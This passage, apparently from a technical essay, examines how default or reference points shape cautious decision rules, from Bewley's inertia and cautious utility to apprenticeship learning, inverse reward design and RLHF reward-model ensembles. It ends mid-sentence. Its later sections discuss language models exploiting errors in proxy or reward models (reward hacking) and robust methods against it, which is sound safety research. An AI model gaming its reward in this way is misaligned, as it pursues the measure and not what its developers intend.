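Economists have studied similar behaviour in people who are uncertain about facts. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Truman Bewley formalised the distinction in *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), which first circulated in 1986. He dropped the standard theory's completeness assumption, which says that a person can rank any two options, and added an assumption he called inertia.

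Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state his rule for choosing between a status quo *g* and an alternative *f*. The person has one utility function *u* and a set *C* of priors, which are probability distributions over the possible states of the world. She leaves *g* for *f* if and only if

E_μ[u(f)] > E_μ[u(g)] for every prior μ in C

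Incompleteness and inertia are separate assumptions. If *f* is better under some priors and *g* is better under others, her preferences do not rank the two, and either choice is consistent with her preferences. The inertia assumption makes her keep the default. Lopomo and colleagues note that the size of the set of priors measures how incomplete her preferences are. With a single prior, she can rank every option, and inertia has no effect.

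Maximin over gains turns this test into a complete ranking. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, use the rule to study markets in which traders start with an endowment ω and follow Bewley's principle. They give each trader the function

V(x) = min over Q in P of E_Q[U(x) − U(ω)]

where *P* is the trader's set of priors. This is the smallest expected gain over the endowment. They prove that any market equilibrium among traders with this function is also an equilibrium under inertia. They add that its exact form is unimportant, and that the smallest ratio of the two expected utilities would have served as well. Both functions pass the same options but can rank them differently, so inertia tells a trader when to move and leaves open which of several acceptable moves to make.

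### From several beliefs to several utility functions

Bewley's agent is uncertain about the facts but has a single utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok give the matching result for uncertainty about values in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They drop completeness but keep the other standard axioms for preferences among lotteries. Under a technical condition on the set of prizes, there is then a set of utility functions such that the person ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets such a set as the functions a person considers plausible candidates for her own preferences.

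*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two conditions indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. It gives axioms for a person with one prior and many utility functions, and shows that a partial form of completeness characterises the two models together.

Unanimity works for either kind of doubt because it needs no common zero or unit. Dana and Le Van (2012), in *No-arbitrage with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the anchored function to sets of utility functions, where it becomes the minimum over *u* of u(X) − u(E), with *E* the endowment. This is maximin over gains. They introduce it to prove that equilibria exist and do not recommend it as a decision rule.

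### Models of status quo bias

People often keep a pension plan, an electricity supplier or an insurance policy simply because they already have it. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), Masatlioglu and Ok propose a theory of rational choice that allows for this. In their model, a person leaves the status quo only for an option that beats it on every utility function in a set. They derive this set from her choices. In their model in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), she maximises utility within limits set by her endowment.

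Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, combines this approach with Bewley's, but starts from behaviour, whereas Bewley derives behaviour from incomplete preferences and inertia. Ortoleva gives the person a complete ranking of options for each possible status quo and another for when there is none. His main axiom requires that if she would choose one option over another when the first is not the status quo, she strictly prefers the first when it is. With some standard axioms, this implies that she has a set of priors and leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under all of them and better under some. In a narrower version, she also has a single best-guess prior inside the set, which she uses to choose among the options that meet this condition.

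The running example shows the effect if we replace priors with weightings of the two hypotheses. Suppose the best guess is equal weights. With no status quo, the agent chooses A, which has the highest average. If Stay is the status quo, A fails, and the agent chooses C, as it did earlier when it used Stay only to screen the options. If A is the status quo, the agent keeps A because every alternative is worse under hypothesis 1.

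Ortoleva's theorem shows that a person who favours the status quo in this way acts as if she had many priors, but it doesn't show that she is right to do so. The experimental evidence is also mixed on whether Bewley's theory describes how people choose. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found choices that fit the theory and that no model with complete preferences could explain. But *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* reports status quo bias when one option had unknown odds and the other had known odds, which the theory did not predict. It suggests that people may keep the status quo because the options are dissimilar.

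### Cautious utility

Bewley's agent resolves doubt by keeping what it has. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe a person who resolves it by preferring a sure thing. She has a set *W* of utility functions for money. For each function *v*, she works out a lottery's certainty equivalent c(p, v), the sure amount that *v* ranks level with the lottery, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these:

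V(p) = inf over v in W of c(p, v)

In their example, a lottery pays $0 or $10,000 with equal probability. The person finds any certainty equivalent from $3,500 to $4,500 plausible, so she will pay at most $3,500.

This method removes the effect of shifting or rescaling a utility function. Suppose one of the functions is the square root of the money received. The expected utility of the lottery is 50, which is also the utility of $2,500. If we multiply the function by 10 and add 7, both utilities become 507, so the lottery is still worth $2,500. With this method, every sure amount of money has the same value under all the hypotheses, whereas with maximin over gains only the default does.

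Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive the rule from incomplete preferences. When the person can't rank a lottery against a sure amount, she takes the sure amount ("when in doubt, go with certainty"). They prove that exactly one complete ranking follows this policy and that it uses the same set of utility functions. This policy can conflict with inertia. Ortoleva cites an experiment in which people who already held a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it, even when they could swap it for one with known odds.

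*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends the rule to changes from a reference point, such as what a person owns. Someone is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. If she is buying, the worst case is that it is worth $1, so she will pay at most $1. If she is selling, the worst case is that she gives up something worth $2, so she won't accept less than $2. At $1.50 she neither buys nor sells. Her uncertainty about the mug's value is enough to produce this gap between buying and selling prices, known as the endowment effect, even though each utility function treats gains and losses alike. Economists usually explain the effect by saying that losses weigh more than equal gains.

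In the mug example, the rule is the same as maximin over gains, with what she owns as the default and dollars as the unit. Unlike Bewley's rule, it also ranks options that she can't compare directly, and it works even if her current position is no longer available.

The choice of unit can change the decision. Suppose a shopper can receive either $3 or two mugs, and she is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. In dollars, the cash is worth 3 and the mugs are worth 2 or 4, so she takes the cash because the mugs' worst case is only 2. In mugs, the two mugs are worth 2 and the cash is worth 3 or 1.5, so she takes the mugs. Whatever serves as the unit looks safe because its measured value can't vary. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing money as the unit has consequences, and that any alternative would need a known value in money, as euros have in dollars. Money is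 a much less suitable unit for an agent choosing between moral theories than for the shopper, since those theories may disagree about what money is worth.

### Reasonable caution or lost gains

An agent that can't rank all its options has a good reason to be slow to move. If it moved whenever at least one hypothesis favoured moving, it could go from C to A because A is better under hypothesis 1, then from A to Stay because Stay is better under hypothesis 2. It would then be worse off under both hypotheses than when it started. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) sets out the general form of this permissive rule, which requires only that the largest gain be at least zero. The rule ranks every pair of options, but the rankings can be inconsistent. Under Bewley's rule, every move is an improvement under every hypothesis, so a series of moves can't leave the agent worse off.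 But an agent that maximises a weighted average also avoids this loss, so this is a reason to prefer inertia to moving freely, but not to weighing the hypotheses.

The case for keeping the default is stronger when the agent has no weights it trusts. Refusing A gives up an expected gain of 7.5 only if we assume equal weights and a common unit. If hypothesis 2's values were multiplied by 100, A's average gain would be −240.

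That defence doesn't work when the agent does have a common unit, because the size of gains and losses still makes no difference under the rule. If A gained 20 million under hypothesis 1 and lost a thousandth under hypothesis 2, the agent would refuse A. Dana and Riedel show how much people can lose this way in a market where individual holdings are uncertain but the total is fixed. Everyone could have a steady income by pooling their holdings. When the sets of priors are small, there is an equilibrium in which they pool. Above a critical level of uncertainty, each person's set includes a prior so favourable to her own holdings that she won't exchange them for the steady income. In one equilibrium, people insure against the risks with known odds but do not trade the uncertain assets.

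Considering decisions separately makes the losses larger. Suppose the agent faces the choice between Stay and A, and also an unrelated choice in which a change would lose 5 under hypothesis 1 and gain 20 under hypothesis 2. Considering each choice separately, the agent refuses both changes. If the values of the two decisions can be added, making both changes gains 15 under either hypothesis. Refusing A is best only if hypothesis 1 has weight 0.2 or less, and refusing the other change is best only if it has weight 0.8 or more, so no weighting makes both refusals best. An agent that uses the rule should apply it to its plans as a whole.

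Inertia is most reasonable when the agent faces a single large, irreversible decision and takes only a few hypotheses seriously. It is hard to defend as a habit across many small decisions. Even in the first case, the default needs some merit of its own, because the rule favours it whether or not it has any.

### Narrowing the set

An agent can become less cautious by dropping the hypotheses it finds least plausible, but it then loses the guarantee for those hypotheses, and the cut-off is arbitrary. Hill (2018) makes the required level of confidence depend on the stakes, and leaves a person's preferences indeterminate when their confidence is below that level. An agent following this idea might use only its most credible hypotheses for a minor decision and its full list for a major one.

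Another approach keeps every hypothesis but limits how much weight each can have. Lopomo and colleagues use a standard method for beliefs, called ε-contamination, which mixes a best guess with any other distribution in the proportions 1 − ε and ε. Applied to values, it gives each option a score of

(1 − ε) × average gain + ε × smallest gain

For A, with equal weights as the best guess, this is 7.5 − 12.5ε, so the agent takes A if ε is below 0.6. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary averaging, and setting it to 1 gives maximin over gains. An implausible hypothesis can then lower an option's score without automatically ruling it out, even if that hypothesis is the exact negation of another. However, the agent again needs a best guess and a common unit. The same is true of the softer criteria in the next section, which average over the worst few per cent of cases.

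The agent could also tolerate small losses. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies a generalisation of Bewley's preferences that adds an allowance for each prior, so that a small enough shortfall doesn't count against an option. With an allowance of 5 under hypothesis 2, A would be acceptable. But these preferences are transitive only when they reduce to Bewley's. Two moves that each lose 5 are acceptable separately, but their combined loss of 10 is not. An agent that measured each move from its latest position could therefore lose a great deal in small steps.

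### Asking for information

Keeping the default can also be a way to wait. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, point out that it can be rational to stay with an option that seems best until convincing information arrives, which saves the effort of deciding again. This explanation fits a person who once chose the status quo on its merits, but it gives less support to a default that nobody chose that way.

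There is evidence that information reduces inertia in people. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that the endowment effect is weaker for familiar goods, and that information about an object's value can shrink or even remove the effect. Which information would help depends on the source of the doubt. Karni and Vierø (2021) devise payment schemes that give people a reason to reveal how incomplete their preferences are, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes.

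An agent that follows maximin over gains may still refuse to learn which hypothesis is correct. Suppose it can choose only between Stay and A, and can learn the correct hypothesis for certain, but doing so lowers the value of the outcome by *k* under each hypothesis. After learning, it would take A under hypothesis 1 and keep Stay under hypothesis 2, for gains of 20 − *k* and −*k*. The smallest gain is −*k*, while staying without asking guarantees a gain of 0, so the agent won't ask however small the loss is. If the default is already the best option under one hypothesis, asking at a loss can only make the agent worse off under that hypothesis.

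Asking helps most when the hypotheses are opposed. With all four options and the three hypotheses from earlier, the agent remained at Stay. If it could learn which hypothesis was correct, it would choose A under the first, C under the second and A under the third, for gains of 20, 6 and 5. It would therefore give up almost 5 in value to learn the answer, if one exists. A robot can ask its designer about lava, but a government unsure how to weigh present people against future ones may have nobody to ask.

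The answer also has to be conclusive. Suppose the agent can choose only between Stay and A, and a free test identifies the correct hypothesis 99% of the time. Taking A whenever the test points to hypothesis 1 has an expected loss of 0.05 under hypothesis 2, so the rule still selects Stay. Inconclusive evidence like this can change the decision only if the agent has a standard for when a hypothesis is implausible enough to drop.

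## Zero points in learning from demonstrations and designed rewards

In the examples so far, the agent began with a finished list of value hypotheses, and the default was a separate choice. A machine that learns what people want gets its hypotheses from evidence, such as a person's demonstrations of a task or a reward function that an engineer wrote. The default can come from the same source, as what the demonstrator did or what the machine did when the engineer tested it. Researchers in this field were already using maximin over gains in 2007.

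### A game against the reward function

In apprenticeship learning, a system watches an expert perform a task and tries to do at least as well, without knowing what the expert is trying to achieve. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) assumes that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of *k* known features with unknown weights. It also assumes that the designer knows which direction of each feature is good, so that more of a feature is never worse. The weights are therefore zero or positive, and the paper scales them to add up to 1.

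Let μ(π) be the list of feature totals that policy π collects on average, with later steps discounted, and let μ_E be the same list for the expert. Under weights *w*, the policy's value is w·μ(π), the weighted sum of its feature totals. Syed and Schapire look for the policy that achieves

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

Learning from an expert's demonstrations can be treated as maximin over gains, with the expert's policy as the default. One player picks a policy to beat the expert, and the other picks feature weights to make that policy lose. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but only the *k* that put all the weight on one feature matter, because a policy's gain under a weighted average of these is never lower than its smallest gain under any one of them. A policy's guaranteed gain is therefore its gain on the feature where it does worst relative to the expert.

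The value v* is never negative. The earlier proof relied on the default being one of the options, but here the learner chooses among lotteries over deterministic policies, and the expert's policy may not be deterministic. Syed and Schapire instead use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that v* stays the same if the weights are chosen before the policy. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal and therefore does at least as well as the expert. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, v* is positive.

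A linear programme could solve the game, but it would need a variable for every deterministic policy, and there are far too many. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which works in rounds:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary planning problem.
3. Compare the policy's feature totals with the expert's.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the better the policy did on that feature, so that weight moves towards the features it neglected.
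5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return a lottery that gives the policy from each round an equal chance.

The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the lottery's value is very likely to be at least the expert's value plus v*, minus a small error. The learner draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout, so the guarantee covers only the expected value, as it did for lotteries between options.

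### The same hypotheses with three different zeros

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a driving simulator with a three-lane highway. The learner had three features at each step. The collision feature was 0 if the car was touching another car and 1/2 otherwise. The off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for slow, medium or fast. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. A third condition had no expert, and the researchers set μ_E to zero.

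| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner with the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner with the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Learner with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The three conditions used the same features and possible weights and differed only in the zero point. With the fast expert as the zero point, the learner crashed once every two seconds. It never crashed when it learned from a far worse driver or without a demonstrator.

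The feature values explain why. The fast expert already has the highest possible scores for speed and for staying on the road. Driving at medium speed would lose 1/4 per step on the speed feature, making the learner worse than the expert under the hypothesis that only speed matters. So the learner has to drive fast, regardless of how many collisions this causes. Driving at medium speed without accidents is enough to beat the bad expert on all three features.

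With no expert, the learner maximises its lowest feature total. A car that never crashes scores 1/2 per step on the collision feature, the maximum possible. Driving fast causes collisions, which lower that score, while medium speed keeps every feature at 1/2 or above.

The maximin criterion explains only part of the learner's good behaviour. No policy can beat the fast expert on speed, so v* is zero in that condition, and copying the expert's 1.1 collisions per second would have satisfied the criterion just as well. The learner crashes less because every round of the algorithm gives some weight to collisions. Similarly, with no expert, driving slowly without accidents would tie with driving at medium speed under the criterion.

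Even without an expert, the learner is measured against a zero point, an imaginary policy that scores zero on every feature. The engineer's encoding determines what that means. Suppose the engineer had subtracted 1/2 from the speed feature, so that slow, medium and fast scored 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The lowest score at medium speed would then be 1/4. The lowest score for driving fast would be higher as long as the car was in a collision less than half the time, so the learner with no expert would drive fast and crash. With an expert as the default, the subtraction would cancel out.

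This was a small demonstration in a toy simulator, with one number reported for each condition and no measure of how much the results varied.

### Mirrored features

The learner could outdo the bad expert because the designer had specified in advance that collisions and grass were bad. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can list both the feature and its negation. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature makes v* zero, and that the learner then copies the expert.

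Any gain on a feature is an equal loss on its negation, so a policy's smallest gain over the expert is minus the largest absolute difference between their feature totals. That is zero only if the policy matches the expert on every feature. In the running example, adding the reverse of hypothesis 2 still allowed a lottery that did better under hypothesis 1. Here every hypothesis has an opposite, so a policy that does better under one does worse under another. The learner can still act differently from the expert if its actions produce the same feature totals.

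An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng aims to match the expert's features directly, and the driving experiment shows a drawback of this. When the method learned from the bad expert, it drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-roads per second. Using the expert as the zero protects the learner from doing worse than the expert, but doing better requires some knowledge of which direction is good for the features. Syed and Schapire advise including both versions of a feature only when its direction is uncertain.

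That knowledge can also come from a rough guess at the rewards. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use costs instead of rewards and allow the cost of each action in each state to be anything from −1 to 1. This set contains the negation of every cost function in it, so the plain game would again leave the learner copying the expert. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from a prior guess at the costs. The larger the penalty, the more the learner follows the guess instead of the expert, so its size reflects how much the designer trusts the guess over a possibly mediocre expert.

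The game is still in use. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a version with an added term that rewards randomness in the policy, and solves it by the same back-and-forth between a reward player and a policy player. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) also reweights a list of reward functions during learning. A reward function gains weight when the learner's current answer falls short under it and loses weight when the demonstrator's answer does. The weights change gradually because a demonstrator who makes mistakes can fall short even under the correct reward function.

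### A written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function provides a different kind of evidence. For the robot in the lava example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment used for training. If φ̃ is the average list of features that the robot collects there when it follows the written weights w̃, then

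P(w̃ | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible list of true weights. The exact calculation has to consider every reward function the designer could have written, which is impractical, so the researchers use two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternatives. The other treats the robot's behaviour in training as if it were β demonstrations by an expert and infers the reward from those.

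The training environment has no lava, so the calculation leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as it was before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds they call Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells in the test maps are lava. In one version, the robot has a lava indicator that was never active in training. In another, two sensors gave matching readings in training, but on lava one indicates the target and the other indicates grass. Two harder versions have no lava indicator and describe each cell only by 50 numbers. In one of these, the designer fits a reward to those numbers directly, and in the other, the designer first trains a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target.

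The robot entered lava less often when it combined the inferred distribution with worst-case planning than when it took the written reward literally. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

### Three reference points for the robot

The evidence does not determine the robot's zero point, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Each gives the robot a different fallback when it is very uncertain.

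The first sets the features of the robot's starting state to zero, so staying there has the same value under every sampled reward function. When those functions disagree strongly about every route, the robot tries to stay where it is.

The second uses the average features from training, so the robot falls back on behaviour that resembles what it did when the designer was watching. This is close to Syed and Schapire's rule, with the robot's own trained behaviour in place of the expert's.

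The third subtracts a different constant for each sampled list of weights *wᵢ*:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ

where ξ ranges over all possible routes and φ(ξ) is a route's features. This is the log normalising constant of a model in which better routes are exponentially more probable. After the subtraction, a route's score is the logarithm of its probability in that model. The robot has no particular route to fall back on. It looks for one that compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis.

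The third reference point behaves much like the zero in minimax regret. Replacing the integral with a sum over the four options in the running example gives constants of about 30.0 and 56.05, almost exactly the values of the best options, 30 and 56. The agent then chooses A, as it does under minimax regret. But if we divide every score by 1,000 under both hypotheses, each constant moves close to the average score plus the logarithm of the number of options, and the agent chooses B. So rescaling all the hypotheses by the same factor can change the choice, which doesn't happen with a fixed default.

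In the researchers' comparison, the average training features worked best. They suggest this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew despite the new terrain. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, which seems correct, since a robot on a map made mostly of lava would have no familiar route. They ran this preliminary comparison to choose a planning method for the main experiment, so it is weak evidence about other settings.

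### One worst case per route or one per step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to decide how often the worst case could change. They could look for the single sampled reward function that is worst for the whole route, or find the worst one separately at each step and add up the results. The two scores for a route ξ are

whole route: minᵢ Σₜ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

per step: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

where *sₜ* is the state at step *t*. Suppose a route crosses one cell of sand and one of gravel. Under one hypothesis sand is worth 5 and gravel −5, and under the other the values are reversed. The whole route is worth 0 under both hypotheses, but its per-step score is −10, because the robot assumes the worst about sand on one step and the worst about gravel on the next. No single hypothesis gives the route that value.

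The per-step method was substantially more reliable in their tests. They think this is because the whole-route method works only if one sampled reward function is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, and a limited sample may not contain one. The per-step method needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind of terrain. It also leaves an ordinary planning problem, while the whole-route method needs a linear programme.

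A per-step score is never higher than the whole-route score. If a route's per-step gains over the default add up to zero or more, the route is still guaranteed to do no worse than the default under the sampled hypotheses. But the default may now score below zero. Suppose the training route was half dirt and half grass, and its average is the reference point. Every dirt step has more dirt than the average and every grass step has more grass, so each step can lose under some hypothesis, even though the whole route matches the average. The robot can then reject its intended fallback behaviour.

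### Missing the pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unknown good things as well as unknown bad ones. It would steer around a giant pot of gold if gold had not appeared in training, because some plausible reward functions penalise it. The agent refused A because of the same caution. They expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

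Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built a version in which the robot asks a person questions. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches and picks the question it expects to be most informative about the whole batch. Each question offers several reward functions, and for each environment the person selects the one that leads to the best behaviour. The robot uses the answers to update its probabilities, and plans for the worst case at each step. Liampas reports that the robot adapted quickly to new features, but lists "blindness to success" among the method's remaining limitations.

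He also tried taking each state's average reward and subtracting a multiple of its variance. This avoids the strict worst case but still needs a reference point. If the weight on a feature is uncertain, the feature adds variance wherever its value is not zero, so the encoding again affects which states look risky.

### Averaging over the worst cases

To take account of probabilities, which a strict worst-case rule ignores, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a softer measure from finance called conditional value at risk. At level α, it is the average result over the worst 1 − α share of cases, weighted by probability. With α = 0.95, a policy's score is its average return under the 5% of reward functions, by probability, that are worst for it. For a random result *X*, including one with a finite list of possible values, the definition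 is

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of [σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α)]

where (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which *X* falls short of σ, or zero if it doesn't. The best σ is the cut-off for the worst cases. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary average, and raising it towards 1 gives the worst case.

Conditional value at risk still depends on the zero. Suppose the agent in the running example gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and averages over the worst 60% of cases. The lower score then has a weight of 5/6 and the higher score a weight of 1/6.

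| Option | Original scores | Hypothesis 2, minus 50 | Gains over Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 16.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| A | 32.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| B | 20.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| C | 19.3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |

The agent chooses A with the original scores, C after the subtraction, and B when it measures gains from Stay. The measure makes the agent less cautious about leaving the default. If the agent averages gains over more than the worst 75% of cases, it chooses A, which the strict rule never allows.

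The zero point matters here because the risk comes from not knowing the reward function. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies conditional value at risk to a problem where the reward function is fixed and the risk comes from chance events along the way. It compares every route with one reference route, which has a single value under the fixed reward function. Subtracting that value changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. When the reward function is uncertain, the reference route has a different value under each hypothesis, and subtracting it can change which hypotheses count as the worst cases.

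### Absolute return or return relative to the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues let the designer balance caution against average performance by maximising

λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α

with λ between 0 and 1. They apply this to two quantities. One is a policy's return, and the other is its return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. They call the second "baseline regret", the name that Petrik, one of the three, had used with other colleagues for the corresponding rule under uncertain dynamics. At λ = 1 the two versions choose the same policy, because the demonstrator's average return is a constant. For smaller λ they can differ.

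To compare them, the researchers built a small grid of white and red cells with unknown rewards and an exit in the bottom right corner. In the single demonstration, the path stays on white cells and ends at the exit. This suggests that white is better than red, but not by how much, and it doesn't show what a robot should do if it starts in the top right, where a shortcut passes through red. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions that fit the demonstration and set α to 0.95.

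At λ = 0, the robot that considers absolute return takes a short cut through a red cell, while the one that measures return relative to the demonstrator's avoids red cells. A simplified example shows why. Suppose one route crosses six white cells, as the demonstrator's did, and another crosses three white cells and one red.

| Route | White costs 4, red costs 5 | White costs 1, red costs 8 | Worst case |
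|---|---|---|---|
| Long, absolute return | −24 | −6 | −24 |
| Short, absolute return | −17 | −11 | −17 |
| Long, relative to the demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, relative to the demonstrator | 7 | −5 | −5 |

With absolute return, the worst hypothesis is that every cell carries a large penalty, so the robot takes the shorter route. The demonstrator also incurred the penalty for white cells, so measuring return relative to the demonstrator's cancels that penalty. The remaining risk is that red cells are much worse than white ones, so the robot keeps to the longer route. As λ rises, this robot's objective increasingly favors the shorter route.

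Each version did best by its own measure. Brown and colleagues deliberately didn't choose a correct reward function for the grid, so the experiment shows how the two versions differ but not which is better. Absolute return is reasonable when the hypotheses share a zero, as in their other case study, where the uncertainty is about what a factory's repairs and breakdowns will cost. It is harder to justify when the zero comes from how the red and white cells are encoded.

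Scale is a separate problem. The researchers set every sampled list of weights to the same length because rescaling a reward function doesn't change which policy is best under that function. But rescaling can change whether the function is among the worst 5%.

Brown and colleagues also compared their method with a fully worst-case one that Syed and Schapire developed with Michael Bowling, after removing its assumption that the direction of each feature is known. As the result on mirrored features predicts, the robot then tried to match the demonstrator's features exactly. It avoided red, but its policy was highly random and didn't always reach the exit quickly. Both versions of the new method did much better.

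Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous movements and explain what the demonstrator's zero does to each feature. The gain over the demonstrator is the sum, over features, of

weight × (policy's total − demonstrator's total)

Uncertainty about a feature's weight adds risk only when the policy and the demonstrator collect different amounts of that feature, and the risk grows with the difference. Places the demonstrator never visited therefore look dangerous. The robot imitates the demonstrator on features whose weights it is uncertain about, but it can still do better on features whose weights it is sure about. Unlike Syed and Schapire's learner, it can get that confidence from evidence. The experiments use absolute return, however, so they don't test this explanation.

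### Criteria in recent work

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the zero point at the optimal policy's return under each reward hypothesis, as minimax regret does, rather than at the demonstrator's return. It requires a policy whose return is within ε of that optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, given what the learner knows about the reward. Unlike minimax regret, this criterion places no limit on how badly the policy does under the least favourable hypotheses, up to a total probability of δ.

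Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, return to a strict worst case and use a default to set both the zero and the unit. They start with a written reward, which they call the proxy, and a reference policy. Their hypotheses are all the reward functions that have a correlation of *r* with the proxy over the situations the reference policy encounters. They rescale each one so that its average under the reference policy is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The worst case for a policy π is then

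r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where *P* is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. The reference policy itself scores zero. If a new policy has P = 1 and χ² = 2, its guaranteed gain is 0.2 when *r* is 0.8, but its worst case is a loss of about 0.52 when *r* is 0.4. A weaker link between the proxy and the true reward therefore makes the agent stay closer to the default.

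Liu and colleagues remark that the average and standard deviation could be any fixed numbers without changing the best policy, which is true because they use the same numbers for every hypothesis. If the reference policy's average were 0 under some hypotheses and −50 under others, the worst case could change, as it did in the running example. Their choice of unit also has a drawback, because a reward function that varies little over what the reference policy does gets a large multiplier, so the rewards it assigns to anything unfamiliar count for more. In situations the reference policy never reaches, the hypotheses can assign arbitrarily bad rewards, and the guarantee covers only policies that avoid those situations.

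They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering grid and language model training. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Part of the difference came from estimating more carefully how far each policy had departed from the reference, since the earlier method also improved when it used the same estimates. All the scores are relative to the reference policy, so the experiments don't compare relative criteria with absolute ones.

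A second version of their method assumes, like Syed and Schapire, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. It gave the best worst-case results when the hypotheses used the features it had trained on. Its performance fell when the researchers tested it with the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from training. The performance of the version without this assumption barely changed.

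## Reference policies as zero points in training from human preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between responses instead of demonstrations or a hand-written reward. They start with a model that can already answer prompts, which serves as the reference policy. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly on the reward model. The choices don't determine the reward's zero, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

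### What comparisons leave undetermined

The usual reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If R(x, a) is the reward for response *a* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, a) − R(x, b)]))

The developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, but it is hard to judge whether a good answer about whales is better than a good answer about tax.

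The unit of reward is less arbitrary than the zero point. People choose a response over one that scores 1 lower about 73% of the time, so reward models fitted this way all measure reward by how consistently people choose. This gives the hypotheses a common unit, but a questionable one, because people may agree more about a trivial fault than about a serious one.

The constants do no harm with a single reward model, because the language model only chooses among responses to the prompt it has received. They matter when developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and score each response by the lowest of their rewards to stop the language model from exploiting an error in any one of them. Suppose two reward models score two responses to a prompt, and we then add 3 to both of model 2's scores.

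| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.22 |
| X, after adding 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.38 |
| Y, after adding 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.66 |

The addition changes which has the higher minimum, from Y to X. But both before and after it, Y has an 82% chance of beating X under model 2 and has the higher average.

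The last column uses a formula from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They score a response by

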